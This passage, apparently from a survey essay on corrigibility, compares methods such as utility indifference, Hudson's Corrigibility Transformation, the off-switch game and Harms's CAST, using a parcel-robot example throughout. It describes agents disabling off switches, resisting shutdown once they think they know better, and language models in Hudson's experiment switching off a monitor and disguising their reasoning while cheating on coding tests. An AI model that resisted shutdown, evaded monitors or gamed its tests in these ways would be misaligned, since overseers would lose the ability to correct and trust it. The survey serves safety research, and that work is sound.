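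The simulated agent has a big advantage over a real one, because it predicts the future by running a copy of its own universe's simulator. A real agent would have to estimate how much reward it would have received without the press. If its estimates were consistently too high, it would get more reward from being corrected than from carrying on, and it would again lobby for an early press.

Holtman later developed a broader approach, counterfactual planning, in which the designer gives the agent a second world model that is wrong on purpose. The agent finds the best action in the altered world and performs it in the real one. If the stop button does nothing in the altered world, the agent finds no advantage in disabling it. Only the planning uses the false model, so the agent's knowledge of the real world can stay accurate. But because the agent plans as if its stop button does nothing, it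 won't prepare for being stopped.

### Ignoring one path of influence

A designer may not want the agent to ignore correction altogether, only its own influence over whether correction comes. Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt formalised this idea in 2022 as path-specific objectives. The designer marks some parts of the world as delicate, meaning that the agent shouldn't use them as a means to its ends. The agent then maximises the effect of its actions on utility, leaving out whatever effect passes through the delicate parts. If D stands for a delicate part and ∅ for a baseline such as standing still, the score of an action a has the form

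E[U(a, D(∅))].

D takes the value it would have had under the baseline, while everything else responds to a.

Suppose the delicate part is the owner's decision to call, which she would make with probability 0.1 if the robot stood still. A robot gets no credit for talking her out of calling, because the evaluator still uses 0.1. Carrying the phone scores 0.855 whether or not the robot dissuades her. But leaving the phone at home still scores 0.95, because it stops a call from arriving without affecting her decision. If the designer marks the arrival of a recall as delicate instead, leaving the phone behind gains nothing. So the method depends on choosing the right variable and on finding it in the world model. It also removes only the incentive to influence that variable. A robot that ignores its effect on the owner's decision may still change her mind by accident, and it has no reason to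 be careful about this.

In a comment on the *Impossibility Proof*, one reader sketched a related method that he called causal utility mixing. It scores an action in two imagined worlds, one where the model forces a press and one where it forces there to be none:

λ_N × E[U_N | do(a), do(no press)] + λ_S × E[U_S | do(a), do(press)].

Here "do" means that the model sets an event directly, whatever would otherwise have caused it. The designer chooses the weights λ_N and λ_S according to how worried she is about needing to shut the agent down. Suppose the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, U_S is 1 if the robot stops and 0 otherwise, and the imagined recall starts with the owner dialling. Carrying the phone scores 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.955. Leaving it at home scores 0.855, because the robot doesn't stop when the owner dials. Unlike the indifferent robot, this one has a reason to charge its phone. It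 also gains nothing by talking the owner out of calling, because she dials in the imagined recall regardless.

The reason to protect the phone has a fixed weight, so a large enough gain in the chance of delivery can outweigh it. If the roads are jammed and swimming across a river would raise that chance from 0.6 to 0.75 but ruin the phone, the swim scores 0.675 and the dry route 0.64. The commenter presented the idea as half-baked. He thought it handled every counterexample he had met, but no utility function seemed to him to represent such an agent, and he had no proof that the agent would stay consistent if it could modify itself. The intelligence virus also remains a problem. It saves the time that trials take even in the world where nobody presses the button, so U_S has to penalize it enough to outweigh that benefit.

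### Penalising changes in what the agent could do

Attainable utility preservation uses inaction as its baseline. Alex Turner (TurnTrout) published it with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli in 2020. The agent has a set of side goals, which needn't have anything to do with its task, and it estimates how well it could pursue each of them. It then pays a penalty for any action that changes those estimates, compared with doing nothing:

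score of a = R(a) − λ × average of |Q_i(a) − Q_i(∅)|.

R is the ordinary reward, Q_i(a) is how well the agent could do at side goal i after taking action a, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Disabling an off switch changes these estimates a lot, because an agent that stays on can do more of almost anything. Suppose the parcel robot's one side goal is fetching milk. It could do this with probability 0.855 if it carries the phone and 0.95 if it doesn't. With λ at 2, the penalty for leaving the phone at home is 2 × 0.095 = 0.19, twice what the robot gains on the parcel. The robot is also penalized for dropping the parcel in the puddle to bring on a recall, because the penalty applies to losses of ability as well as gains.

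Turner and his co-authors tested this in a small gridworld, where an agent moves one square at a time. The agent has to reach a goal square, but the episode ends if it doesn't disable its off switch within two steps. An agent that maximises reward disables the switch, while the agent with the penalty leaves it alone and is shut down.

The baseline works less well when something breaks. If the phone's battery is about to run out and the robot does nothing, it will be free of recalls and have a 0.95 chance of fetching milk. Charging the battery brings that chance back down to 0.855, so the robot is penalized for charging it. An agent penalized for changing its own abilities will likewise leave a broken off switch broken. Nayebi's assistant uses an extended version of this side-effect penalty as only one of its five functions, and a separate function protects access to the switch, so corrigibility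 doesn't depend on the penalty alone.

### Letting the agent refuse

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson 2026, ICML) presents a method for turning almost any existing goal into a corrigible one. The method starts by allowing the agent to say no.

Hudson illustrates the problem using a gridworld in which an agent has to cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. A nearby button disables these requests. With no added rule or reward, the agent walks to its target and refuses any request. If the designer forbids refusal, the agent first detours to push the button. If she rewards accepting requests, it loops back over the tile to trigger one.

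An earlier approach, safely interruptible agents, avoided the detour by leaving the agent and its interruptions out of the state the agent reasons about. Hudson objects that this requires an agent that doesn't know its own situation. He criticizes one of Holtman's designs on similar grounds, though the model behind Holtman's safety layer does include the agent, its sensors and the people around it.

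The transformation works in four steps:

1. Every action comes in two versions, a₀, which refuses any correction that arrives during the action, and a₁, which accepts it. Refusing costs nothing. Hudson compares this to replacing a "Shut Down" button with one marked "Please Shut Down".
2. The agent predicts how much of its original reward it would collect if it took the action, refused corrections and went on pursuing the original goal. Call this prediction Q(s, a₀), where s is the current state.
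3. The new reward for either version is this same prediction, plus a small bonus δ for the version that accepts.
4. The agent chooses each action only for its immediate reward, and receives that reward after choosing but before acting.

In symbols, the reward for version i of an action is

R_C(s, aᵢ) = Q(s, a₀) + δ if i = 1, and Q(s, a₀) if i = 0.

The first step makes it pointless to sabotage the button. An agent that can refuse without penalty gains nothing from that detour, so taking it lowers the prediction. The third step then makes it pointless to refuse. Suppose the parcel robot can hide its phone before leaving, which takes a little time, and δ is 0.02.

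| Plan | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Carry the phone and refuse calls | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Carry the phone and accept calls | 0.855 | 0.97 |
| Hide the phone and refuse calls | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Hide the phone and accept calls | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The robot favours refusing under its original goal but accepting under the transformed one. It gets the bonus for being willing to accept, whether or not anyone calls, so it has no reason to provoke a call. The puddle would only reduce its predicted chance of delivery.

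The agent has to be short-sighted, or myopic. If it added up its transformed rewards over the whole errand, it would again want to avoid a correction, because a correction would end those rewards. It still plans ahead, because the prediction covers the whole future. The agent also receives its reward before the action happens, so it can't use the action to tamper with its score.

### What the guarantee covers

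Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would be the same even if its goal were certain to survive every correction sent through a designated channel. He proves that the transformation makes any "basic" goal corrigible, meaning any goal that doesn't value the agent's having a particular goal for its own sake. Until the first request for a correction, the transformed agent also achieves the original goal as well as an agent that pursues it directly. No corrigible goal does better when performance is measured as if the goal survived every correction.

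The result about performance assumes that the consequences of an action don't depend on the goal behind it. This assumption fails if people treat the agent differently because they know its goal, though Hudson expects them to cooperate more with a corrigible agent. He also assumes that the agent reasons causally, choosing actions for what they bring about. A reader objected in the comments on *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals* that language models can follow other decision theories. Hudson replied that training will probably select against those theories, and that developers could train for causal reasoning directly, though he worried that such training wouldn't be robust.

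Another of Hudson's theorems bears on whether a search over outcomes can aim at corrigibility. He calls a goal interruptible if the agent is also willing to let someone stop it partway through an action. He proves that when the agent has a rich enough set of actions, every interruptible goal is "non-consequentialist", meaning that the score depends on the current state and the action, not on the result. An interruption changes the result, so an agent that scores results will prefer an action that makes interruption less likely. Suppose such an agent is a parcel robot that can walk past its owner's window or through the park. If she is likely to stop it at the window and the routes are otherwise equal, it will choose the park.

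This supports part of Yudkowsky's view, but the transformed agent is "non-consequentialist" only in a narrow sense. The evaluator scores a plan by predicting how well it would turn out if the agent refused to stop, and an internal search can compare plans by that score as easily as by any other. The theorem excludes only a search that scores plans by what will actually happen.

The betting proof applies here too, and it shows a problem with the word "costlessly". Suppose that declining a call takes the robot a minute, which lowers its chance of delivery from 0.95 to 0.90. With a 10 per cent chance of a call, the robot predicts a 0.945 chance of delivery if it carries the phone and 0.95 if it leaves the phone at home. The bonus is the same in both cases, so it leaves the phone behind. It still counts as corrigible by Hudson's definition, because it is avoiding the lost minute and not the correction.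 A bet on whether the phone will ring can also give the robot a reason to avoid calls. It bets sensibly, since it predicts calls at their true rate, but once it has bet that the phone won't ring, it has a reason to keep its owner from calling. If the bet is on whether the robot will stop, it bets as foolishly as the 2015 agent, because its predictions assume that it never stops.

Hudson notes that the method also misses actions that prevent corrections without any sacrifice, and advises building correction channels so that disrupting them always requires some sacrifice. That may be difficult when the channel is a phone, since leaving a phone behind is usually easier than carrying it.

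### Three experiments

Hudson's first experiment extends the shutdown gridworld. The agent has to cross two tiles, each of which shuts it down 90 per cent of the time, and each tile has its own button that disables it. Only one tile is a designated channel, so the agent should disable the other, leave the designated one working and accept its shutdown signals. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 32. Hudson compared the transformation with ordinary training, with bonuses of 2 and 128 for shutting down on request, and with an agent that had no way to refuse. He trained each version 64 times. The results below are for runs in which both tiles were active at the start.

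| Training | Runs in which the agent accepted shutdown | Runs in which it disabled the designated tile |
|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility Transformation | 89% | 3% |
| Ordinary reward | 6% | 11% |
| Bonus of 2 | 6% | 11% |
| Bonus of 128 | 9% | 11% |
| No way to refuse | 0% | 63% |

Since the tile sends a signal only 90 per cent of the time, 89 per cent is close to the maximum. When the designated tile was off from the start, the transformed agent reached the goal in every run, so it wasn't just prone to stopping.

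The agent that couldn't refuse sabotaged the channel, as the theory predicts. The agent with a bonus of 128 went against the theory by refusing most requests, even though shutting down was worth four times as much to it as reaching the goal. All the agents had first practised on examples in which they only refused, and 1,024 further episodes were apparently too few for this one to learn which behaviour earned the most reward. The transformation's lead over the bonuses is therefore some evidence about ease of learning, but little evidence about which incentives are better.

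In the second experiment, an agent earned a reward of 1 for each fruit it picked. Picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered a correction, after which a different policy took over and picked only ripe fruit. Ideally, the agent should ignore supervision when picking fruit and accept correction. With fruit on 60 per cent of the squares, the transformed agent accepted correction 98 per cent of the time, against 5 per cent for an agent trained in the ordinary way. An agent that couldn't refuse correction learned to avoid it. It picked an average of 0.33 fruits under supervision, compared with 7.82 for the ordinary agent, and also picked fewer ripe fruits. An agent given a large bonus for accepting correction did so 96 per cent of the time, but this fell to 74 per cent when only a fifth of the squares had fruit, while the transformed agent's rate was still 95 per cent.

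The third experiment used language models without training them. Hudson gave three models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo, 64 coding problems whose tests no honest solution can pass. He told them in the prompt to cheat, and warned that a monitor would read their reasoning and stop the code from running if it detected the plan. When the models could switch off the monitor, they did so in 73 per cent of cases on average, ranging from 33 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B to 100 per cent for GLM-5-Turbo. With a prompt based on the transformation, the average fell to 1 per cent. Attempts to disguise their reasoning, which came mostly from Kimi-K2.5, fell from about 17 per cent to almost none. The models cheated about as often as before, and the monitor caught them nearly every time.

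The prompt explains most of these large effects. It told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor, "but without actually disabling the monitor". The original prompt had told them to avoid getting caught. So the experiment shows that the models followed an instruction to leave the monitor on. To show that the transformation itself made the difference, Hudson would need to compare this prompt with one that only asked the models to pass the tests and not touch the monitor. He expects training on the transformed reward to work more robustly than a prompt, and suggests testing this.

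Training would also raise problems, because the agent must accurately predict what would happen if it refused, and it can learn this only if refusals sometimes work. Hudson suggests that early in training, even the accepting version of an action should lead to a correction only some of the time. The commenter on his 2025 post thought that this much practice with an incorrigible learner would be feasible only in simulation. In reply, Hudson proposed starting from a pretrained model that already knows a lot about the world, and he regarded the remaining risk as common to all training of advanced AI. But his method adds to that risk, because if training fails to instil the new goal, the overseer has an agent with the old goal and a working way to refuse her.

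### Whether the next machine obeys

Counterfactual methods are weakest at governing what an agent builds. An agent that assumes nobody will press its button has no reason to put a button on the assistants it builds. In *Simplifying Corrigibility*, Hudson replies that this shouldn't count against a theory of corrigibility. He argues that only resistance to correction is anti-natural, meaning that a ranking of final states can't straightforwardly capture its absence. He groups building an incorrigible AI with steering an asteroid into the Earth or removing the oxygen from the atmosphere, as disasters that a corrigible AI might cause through a failure of what he calls safe exploration. He would address them all with a goal that favours low-impact, reversible outcomes, which a designer can put into the ordinary utility function.

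Separating the problems is sensible. Creating an assistant that nobody can switch off is clearly irreversible, so a good enough preference for reversibility would exclude it, even if that preference wasn't defined in terms of corrigibility. Hudson concedes that nobody has such a preference ready to install.

Hudson's claim that a ranking of final states can express it is harder to accept. He would rank a state higher the easier it is to return from it to the initial state. But Skalse and Abate's example of the locking door shows that the ease of returning depends on how the world works, not only on where the agent ends up. A commenter raised a similar difficulty about manipulation, which Hudson also treats as a matter of safe exploration. The commenter asked how anyone could tell, by looking at the universe in 100 years, whether an AI had manipulated him in 2032. Hudson answered that the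 tools for low-impact action don't exist yet, and that he would use them to avoid manipulation only long enough to turn a corrigible AI into a fully aligned one.

A parcel robot also never needs to move an asteroid, but sending a second robot to help may often be useful, and the version without a phone is slightly faster. A general penalty on large effects has to be strong enough to stop the robot from sending that version, but weak enough to let it send a second robot at all.

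By 2026, Hudson had added a direct remedy, an extended transformation that lets the agent refuse corrections on behalf of everything it creates, so that corrigible assistants serve its original goal at least as well as incorrigible ones. The transformation then subtracts a penalty, larger than anything the agent could gain, for any action that creates an incorrigible agent. The proof assumes the set of such actions is known. Hudson suggests that in the short term, developers could approximate it as actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. His 2024 post had recommended reversibility to avoid having to identify forbidden actions, and with any such list, the agent may find an action its designers left off.

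### The methods compared

The four conditions for a target show where the methods differ. The last column of the table concerns work before any correction arrives.

| Method | Blocking correction | Provoking correction | Upkeep, including successors | Useful work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | No incentive | None if the model sets the button by fiat; otherwise some | No reason for either | Good, apart from bad bets |
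| Holtman's safety layer | No incentive, given accurate estimates | No incentive, given accurate estimates | Protects the layer; proof covers successors in non-hostile universes | Good, if the agent predicts well |
| Path-specific objective | No incentive through the chosen path | No incentive through the chosen path | No reason for either | Good, if the chosen path is the right one |
| Causal utility mixing | Costs a fixed amount | No incentive | Some reason, if the imagined correction begins with the overseer | Depends on the weights |
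| Attainable utility preservation | Penalised | Penalised | May penalise repairs | Less as the penalty grows |
| Corrigibility Transformation | No incentive if refusal is free and sabotage isn't | No incentive | No reason for upkeep; penalty for listed kinds of successor | As good as the original goal |

Most of the methods make the agent indifferent to whether a correction comes, which is why they do well in the first two columns and badly in the third. Causal utility mixing does better because it includes the agent's response to a correction in the score, but it then has to assign a value to that response.

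The overseer can take over some of the upkeep. In *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals*, Hudson recommends a network of several shutdown signals, including a dead man's switch that goes off when anything disrupts another channel. A parcel robot with this switch would stop when its phone ran out of battery, and it would have no reason to resist stopping. The owner would still have to charge the phone herself, but if she forgot, she would lose a parcel rather than control of the robot.

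## Targets defined by the overseer's preferences or power

A relational target scores plans by reference to the overseer, so unlike most counterfactual methods, it could give an agent a reason to favor correction. Suppose a parcel robot's score is how well the errand turns out for its owner. If she knows more about that than the robot does, the robot can learn something useful when she calls.

### The off-switch game

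*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a small model of this idea. A robot's score is equal to a human's utility. The robot is considering an action but doesn't know what the action is worth to her. It can act immediately without consulting her, switch itself off for a score of 0, or announce the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

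Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately scores 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8. If the robot waits, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot would give up as much as 3.2 to keep its off switch working, so it has a reason to maintain the switch that an indifferent agent lacks. It also gains nothing by influencing her decision. Persuading her to allow everything would reduce the score to 2.8, and provoking her to press the switch when the action is good would lose 10.

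Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human decides rationally, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her. But the press has to give information about the action's value. If a loose wire switched the robot off four times in ten regardless of that value, waiting would score only 0.6 × 2.8 = 1.68, and the robot would do better to bypass the wire.

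People also make mistakes. Suppose the overseer makes the wrong decision one time in ten. Waiting then scores 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 8 = 5.08, which still beats 2.8. But if the robot becomes certain that the action is worth +10, acting scores 10 and waiting scores 9, so it disables the switch. With these numbers, it does so once it is more than about 88 per cent sure that the action is good, because it then expects to lose more from her wrongly stopping a good action than it would gain from her rightly stopping a bad one.

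Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger a big red off switch. They also derive a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about the action's value form a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

incentive to wait = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π′ is how quickly the human's probability of allowing the action rises with its value to her, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and her decisions track her interests. The second is the value her interventions would lose if they were as random as the loose wire. As the robot learns, σ² shrinks, so the first term fades while the second remains.

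In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations, the robot was most useful when it was exactly as uncertain as its evidence justified. Making it more uncertain strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same tradeoff. A robot that is too certain has less reason to let anyone switch it off, while one that is too uncertain is too inefficient to be useful. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human first sends the robot a signal about her preferences. If she isn't fully rational, the robot keeps its off switch only if it remains uncertain.

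*The Veto Variable* (2026) discusses a related result by Milli and colleagues, who showed that a robot with a good model of an imperfect human can serve her better by acting on her underlying preferences than by following her instructions literally. A robot that scores plans only by how well they serve her therefore has a reason to disobey whenever it thinks she is wrong.

### Learning enough to stop deferring

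In the game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself. Suppose the robot could find out for certain what the action is worth to the overseer by studying her, but doing so lowered its score by 0.5. Its expected score would be 0.6 × 10 − 0.5 = 5.5, compared with 5.08 for waiting for an overseer who errs one time in ten.

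Yudkowsky has used this as the starting point for an objection to the whole approach. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* imagines an AI that considers three utility functions equally likely to be the true one. It starts pursuing the first, sees its programmers heading for the shutdown button, and concludes that the true function must be the second or the third. It believes that if the programmers shut it down, they would pursue something fairly good according to the true function.

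For example, suppose the AI would score 100 on whichever function it pursues and 0 on the other. If it guesses, or divides its effort equally, it expects 50. If the humans would score 60 on the true function without the AI, shutdown looks better than either. But the AI can also avoid shutdown, find out which function is true, and pursue that one. If finding out lowers its score by 5, it gets 95.

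The problem can start before the AI finishes learning. If it can foresee that it will eventually know enough to do without its overseers, it has a reason to avoid shutdown now. Arbital describes an extreme case in which a sufficiently advanced AI takes its programmers apart to learn everything about them, updates on the results and carries on. One reader asked whether an AI that expected most outcomes to be terrible would be too careful to do this, but then wondered whether such caution would restrict it to very small steps until it was more certain of its target.

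If a designer made the AI believe that it can't learn the true utility function by observation, the AI would lose its reason to defer. It had that reason only because it expected the humans' behaviour to depend on the true function, in which case it can learn about the function by watching them. If their behaviour reveals nothing, shutting down for them has no special value. The AI then averages over the uncertainty it can't resolve and acts as though it had a single fixed utility function.

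Arbital suggests that the AI would need to believe that its reasoning about its goal will end up wrong even after it accounts for this belief. The entry compares this to Death in Damascus, a decision theory puzzle in which Death, who predicts people's choices extremely well, tells you that you will die in whichever of two cities you choose. Nobody has turned this comparison into a working design.

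### Russell's replies

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper, has disputed the objection. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports an exchange between him and Yudkowsky. CHAI is Russell's research centre at Berkeley. "Assistance games" are the broader family of designs in which an AI tries to maximise a human utility function that it has to infer.

Russell points out that staying on to observe people is itself an action, and the AI may not know whether they would allow it, since it might be using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. The off-switch argument then applies again, so the AI should announce its plan and wait. Yudkowsky answers that an AI stops investigating when it expects no more evidence worth having, even if it is still uncertain. It can foresee reaching that point and protect itself until then. Russell's reply works if asking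 people is the best way to find out whether they would object, but an AI that can predict their objections more reliably than they can voice them has less reason to ask.

Russell also argues that the objection assumes an AI that is certain of a terrible goal, such as filling the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. That could happen only if the AI had started by assigning zero probability to what people really want. He adds that if the AI settles on a utility function that is 0.1 per cent off, people should still get at least 99.9 per cent of the benefit, probably far more than they would get on their own. Yudkowsky thinks that any learning rule anyone can currently state would settle on something much further from human values, and that maximising it would destroy everything people care about. He concedes that a perfect rule would produce an AI worth trusting with everything.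 But the AI still wouldn't let anyone edit its rule, so the programmers couldn't add a line of code they had left out.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* identifies the crux as whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human utility that nobody can correct. A commenter on *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* agrees that uncertainty matters only while there is still something to learn, but doesn't find the problem of fully updated deference very compelling. That view is reasonable for someone who expects learning to go well, since an AI that understood people's interests and served them better than they could would be right to ignore a mistaken shutdown. Such an AI wouldn't need an off switch, but corrigibility is meant to help when the designers have made a mistake. Uncertainty about preferences provides corrigibility only while the AI considers its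 overseers the best source of evidence.

A more practical objection is that today's networks learn by gradient descent, which has no obvious place to insert uncertainty about a human's utility function. Russell replied that older kinds of program exist, and that a game-playing system such as AlphaZero still searches a tree of moves. Yudkowsky granted this for simple goals in environments that programmers fully understand, but nobody knows how to aim such a search at real objects rather than, say, a webcam image. A relational target needs more than that, because the search has to find both the overseer and what she values.

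### One wrong sign

The off-switch theorem also assumes that the AI's beliefs about the human are correct. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when they are wrong. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the formal framework behind assistance games. In the paper's game, a risky action gives the human a reward of 2 in half of all cases and −50 in the other half, while a safe action always gives her 1. Only she knows which case she is in. The AI has the right formula for her reward nine times in ten. Otherwise the formula contains a sign error, so the AI counts the loss as a gain.

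A faulty AI thinks the risky action is better than the safe one in both cases, so nothing the overseer says can make it choose the safe one. It takes the losing gamble 5 per cent of the time, which loses her 2.5 on average. Since no round earns more than 2, no strategy has a positive average payoff for her. Adding a shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty AI sees no reason to obey it. It is uncertain about which case she is in, but it is certain of the formula, which contains the mistake.

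If the designers hard-code obedience to shutdown, the human can ask for the safe action and shut the AI down if it disobeys. This earns an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But if Carey adds a route around the place where the button works, the faulty AI takes it and the average is negative again. Giving the AI a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when it isn't faulty, so the human gets nothing.

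Milli and colleagues proposed a safeguard in which the AI obeys orders for a trial period and checks whether its model predicts them. If the predictions are poor, it keeps obeying. Carey gives an example in which the AI can't tell a good action from a bad one. It then predicts the human's orders perfectly, passes the check, and performs the bad action from then on. If the good action was shutting down, the AI permanently ignores shutdown orders.

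Carey chose the size of the loss and the probability of the error, so we can learn little from his games about how often such failures would happen. They show that one mistake can remove the incentive to obey, which is a serious weakness in a method meant to handle mistakes. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that programmers could check separately, in an AI with no reason to remove it and some small reason to keep it. He thought it possible to describe such a system within CIRL.

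The game also fixes the human's utility before the robot moves, so the robot can't alter it. Outside the game, a robot that scores plans by how satisfied its owner will be afterwards could lose her parcel and still score well by persuading her that she never cared about it. To prevent this, the designer could score plans by the preferences she had when the robot set out. But then the robot has no reason to cooperate if she changes her mind halfway and wants milk instead, and much of the purpose of corrigibility is to let her change her mind.

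### Corrigibility as the only goal

Harms's proposal, Corrigibility as Singular Target (CAST), gives the AI the sole objective of empowering its overseer to understand, guide, correct and control it. This objective scores what the overseer is able to do, not what she wants. Harms published the proposal in June 2024 as a series of posts beginning with *0. CAST*. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) presents a shorter version with a programme of experiments.

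Harms told Robert Wiblin that earlier researchers had tried to build agents that pursued a useful goal, such as curing cancer, while also being corrigible. The useful goal still gives such an agent the usual reasons to resist shutdown. In CAST, curing cancer is only an instruction. The AI follows it because obeying instructions is part of keeping the overseer in control, so it has no reason to continue once she tells it to stop. A CAST parcel robot wouldn't leave its phone at home to raise the chance of delivery from 0.855 to 0.95, because it values delivery only insofar as the overseer wants it.

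Potham and Harms explain the idea largely through small examples. In one, an AI finds a refrigerator door open, closes it and tells the overseer. If she wanted the food warm, she can still warm it later, but spoiled food can't be restored. In another, she tells the AI to throw away everything in the pantry, and it gives the unexpired cans to a food bank. Potham and Harms count this as a failure because the AI was pursuing something other than her control. They also count an AI's refusal to write Holocaust denial for its overseer as a failure. Harms considers misuse a major danger of the approach and would want only wise representatives to be in charge of such an AI.

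He also hoped that corrigibility would be easier to reach than human values, because it is a simpler idea and because a nearly corrigible AI would help its overseer remove its remaining faults. He pictured this as a basin, in which an AI that started anywhere inside would move towards full corrigibility. But in *0. CAST* he acknowledged that the anti-naturality Yudkowsky describes might push the AI away from corrigibility, and he didn't know which effect would be stronger.

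### The measure, term by term

To give an evaluator something to calculate, Harms proposed a measure of the overseer's power. In its simplest form,

power(x) = E[v(d)] − E[v(d′)].

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the situation, including the AI and how it behaves.
- v and v′ are two sets of values, drawn independently from Q, a fixed distribution over the values a person might have.
- In the first term, the overseer's values are v′ but she acts as someone with values v would. The result is d.
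- In the second term, her values are v′ and she acts on them. The result is d′.
- v(d) and v(d′) are how good those results are according to v.

The first term measures how well a set of values is satisfied when the overseer acts on it, and the second measures how well it is satisfied when she acts on some other set. The difference measures how much her choices matter.

Suppose the owner is equally likely to value having a parcel posted or having milk fetched. The errand she values is worth 1 to her, and the other is worth 0. If a robot follows her instructions, the first term is 1, because the robot serves whichever value she acts on. The second term is 0.5, because an instruction based on one randomly drawn value serves another randomly drawn value half the time. Her power is therefore 0.5.

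If the robot has manipulated her into always saying "parcel", her instructions no longer depend on the values they are supposed to express, so both terms are 0.5 and her power is 0. The robot also gains nothing by changing what she values, because the measure draws values from Q regardless of her real ones.

This also addresses the problem of fully updated deference, in which an AI that tries to satisfy its overseer's preferences stops needing her instructions once it has learned those preferences. Under Harms's measure, the AI may know that she values milk, but the first term also covers what would happen if she acted as someone who wanted the parcel posted. The AI does well on that term only if it would post the parcel in that case. Harms therefore expected it to stay obedient however much it knew about her.

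Even in 2024 he said the measure almost certainly didn't capture what he meant by corrigibility, but he thought it gave a better solution to a simple version of the shutdown problem than any he had seen.

### How ruining the world scores higher

In November 2025 Harms reported that an AI maximising this measure would have an incentive to ruin the universe. He has since added a note to *0. CAST* saying that the formalism "failed catastrophically".

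The flaw comes from the second term, in which the owner's action always matches her values. For example, a robot that can tell what its owner values could obey when her instruction doesn't match her values and ruin everything when it does, a loss of 10 under either set of values. The table compares this rule with ordinary obedience. "Same" means that the measure draws the same value twice, and "different" means that it draws one of each.

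| Values drawn | Share of cases | Obedience | Ruin when they match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | One half | 1 − 1 = 0 | −10 − (−10) = 0 |
| Different | One half | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−10) = 11 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 5.5 |

In one case in the second row, the measure scores the parcel but the owner values milk. In the first term she asks for the parcel, which doesn't match her values, so the robot posts it and scores 1. In the second term she asks for milk, which does match, so the robot ruins everything and scores −10. Subtracting −10 adds 10 to the total. When the values drawn are the same, the two terms describe identical events and cancel, so the ruin doesn't lower the total. If the robot could do damage scored at −100, the rule would score 50.5.

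In practice, people's instructions mostly match their values, so the robot would obey only in the formula's hypothetical cases and would do damage in real ones. Harms thinks the robot could easily do this damage by making itself incorrigible and then turning as much of the universe as possible into garbage.

Harms considered two repairs. The obvious one is to drop the second term and maximise only how well values do when she acts on them. This correctly ranks obedience, which scores 1, above the ruin rule, which scores (1 − 10) / 2 = −4.5. But when her instruction is ambiguous, the AI does best by guessing at typical or simple values. Most values are easier to serve with more resources, so it might gather power for itself until she makes her meaning clear. Harms notes that it would at least have a reason to give her a good way to clarify.

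The other repair adds a third, independent set of values. In the second term, she now acts on v′ but her real values are the third set, so her action no longer always matches her values. The ruin rule then scores 0.25, against 0.5 for obedience. Harms disliked the added complexity and the remaining minus sign, and a simple calculation supports him. Suppose a robot does whatever she asks but makes the result worth −10 to anyone with the values she didn't express. The first term is 1 and the second averages (1 − 10) / 2 = −4.5, so this robot also scores 5.5, eleven times the score for plain obedience.

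Harms concluded that he should keep the formalism only as a cautionary tale. He had warned readers not to trust his mathematics, but none of the researchers who read it seemed to notice the flaw. He found it only while working through a toy problem for someone else. Potham and Harms's programme includes training simulated agents on a formal measure of corrigibility and reusing what they learn as a reward for language models, so an error like this could have passed from the formula into a trained system.

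### What he kept

Harms still thinks corrigibility should be the only target. His case for it never depended on the formula, since developers could train an AI on examples of corrigible behaviour without calculating anyone's power. He also still thinks that a near miss on corrigibility is easier to recover from than one on human values, and that instincts for self-protection would erode corrigibility in an AI that also had other goals.

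But he has become less confident about the basin. Two AIs can behave almost equally corrigibly despite being built very differently, so the last improvement might need a new architecture instead of a small adjustment. He compares testing to repairing an engine that makes a grinding noise, where the mechanic can drive the car after the noise stops to check whether the fault is gone too. Developers can't safely do the same with a superintelligent AI, and without a theory of how minds work, they may only be removing the signs of incorrigibility. He now expects useful feedback to run out well before anyone has an AI that is corrigible in unfamiliar situations.

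A reviewer of *0. CAST* replied that the problem with feedback is an objection to current methods of training and checking AIs, not to the choice of target, and saw little need for a formalism under those methods. This is a fair defence of CAST as advice to developers, but it leaves a gap for an internal search. The evaluator has to score plans by some measure, and if nobody has written a sound measure of the overseer's power, it will use whatever version of the idea training produced.

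### Other ways to measure control

Alex Turner proposed a more modest condition in 2020, which he calls non-obstruction. It starts with a set S of goals that a person might have. For every goal P in S, she must do at least as well with the AI switched on as she would have done if it had stayed off:

V_P(on) ≥ V_P(off).

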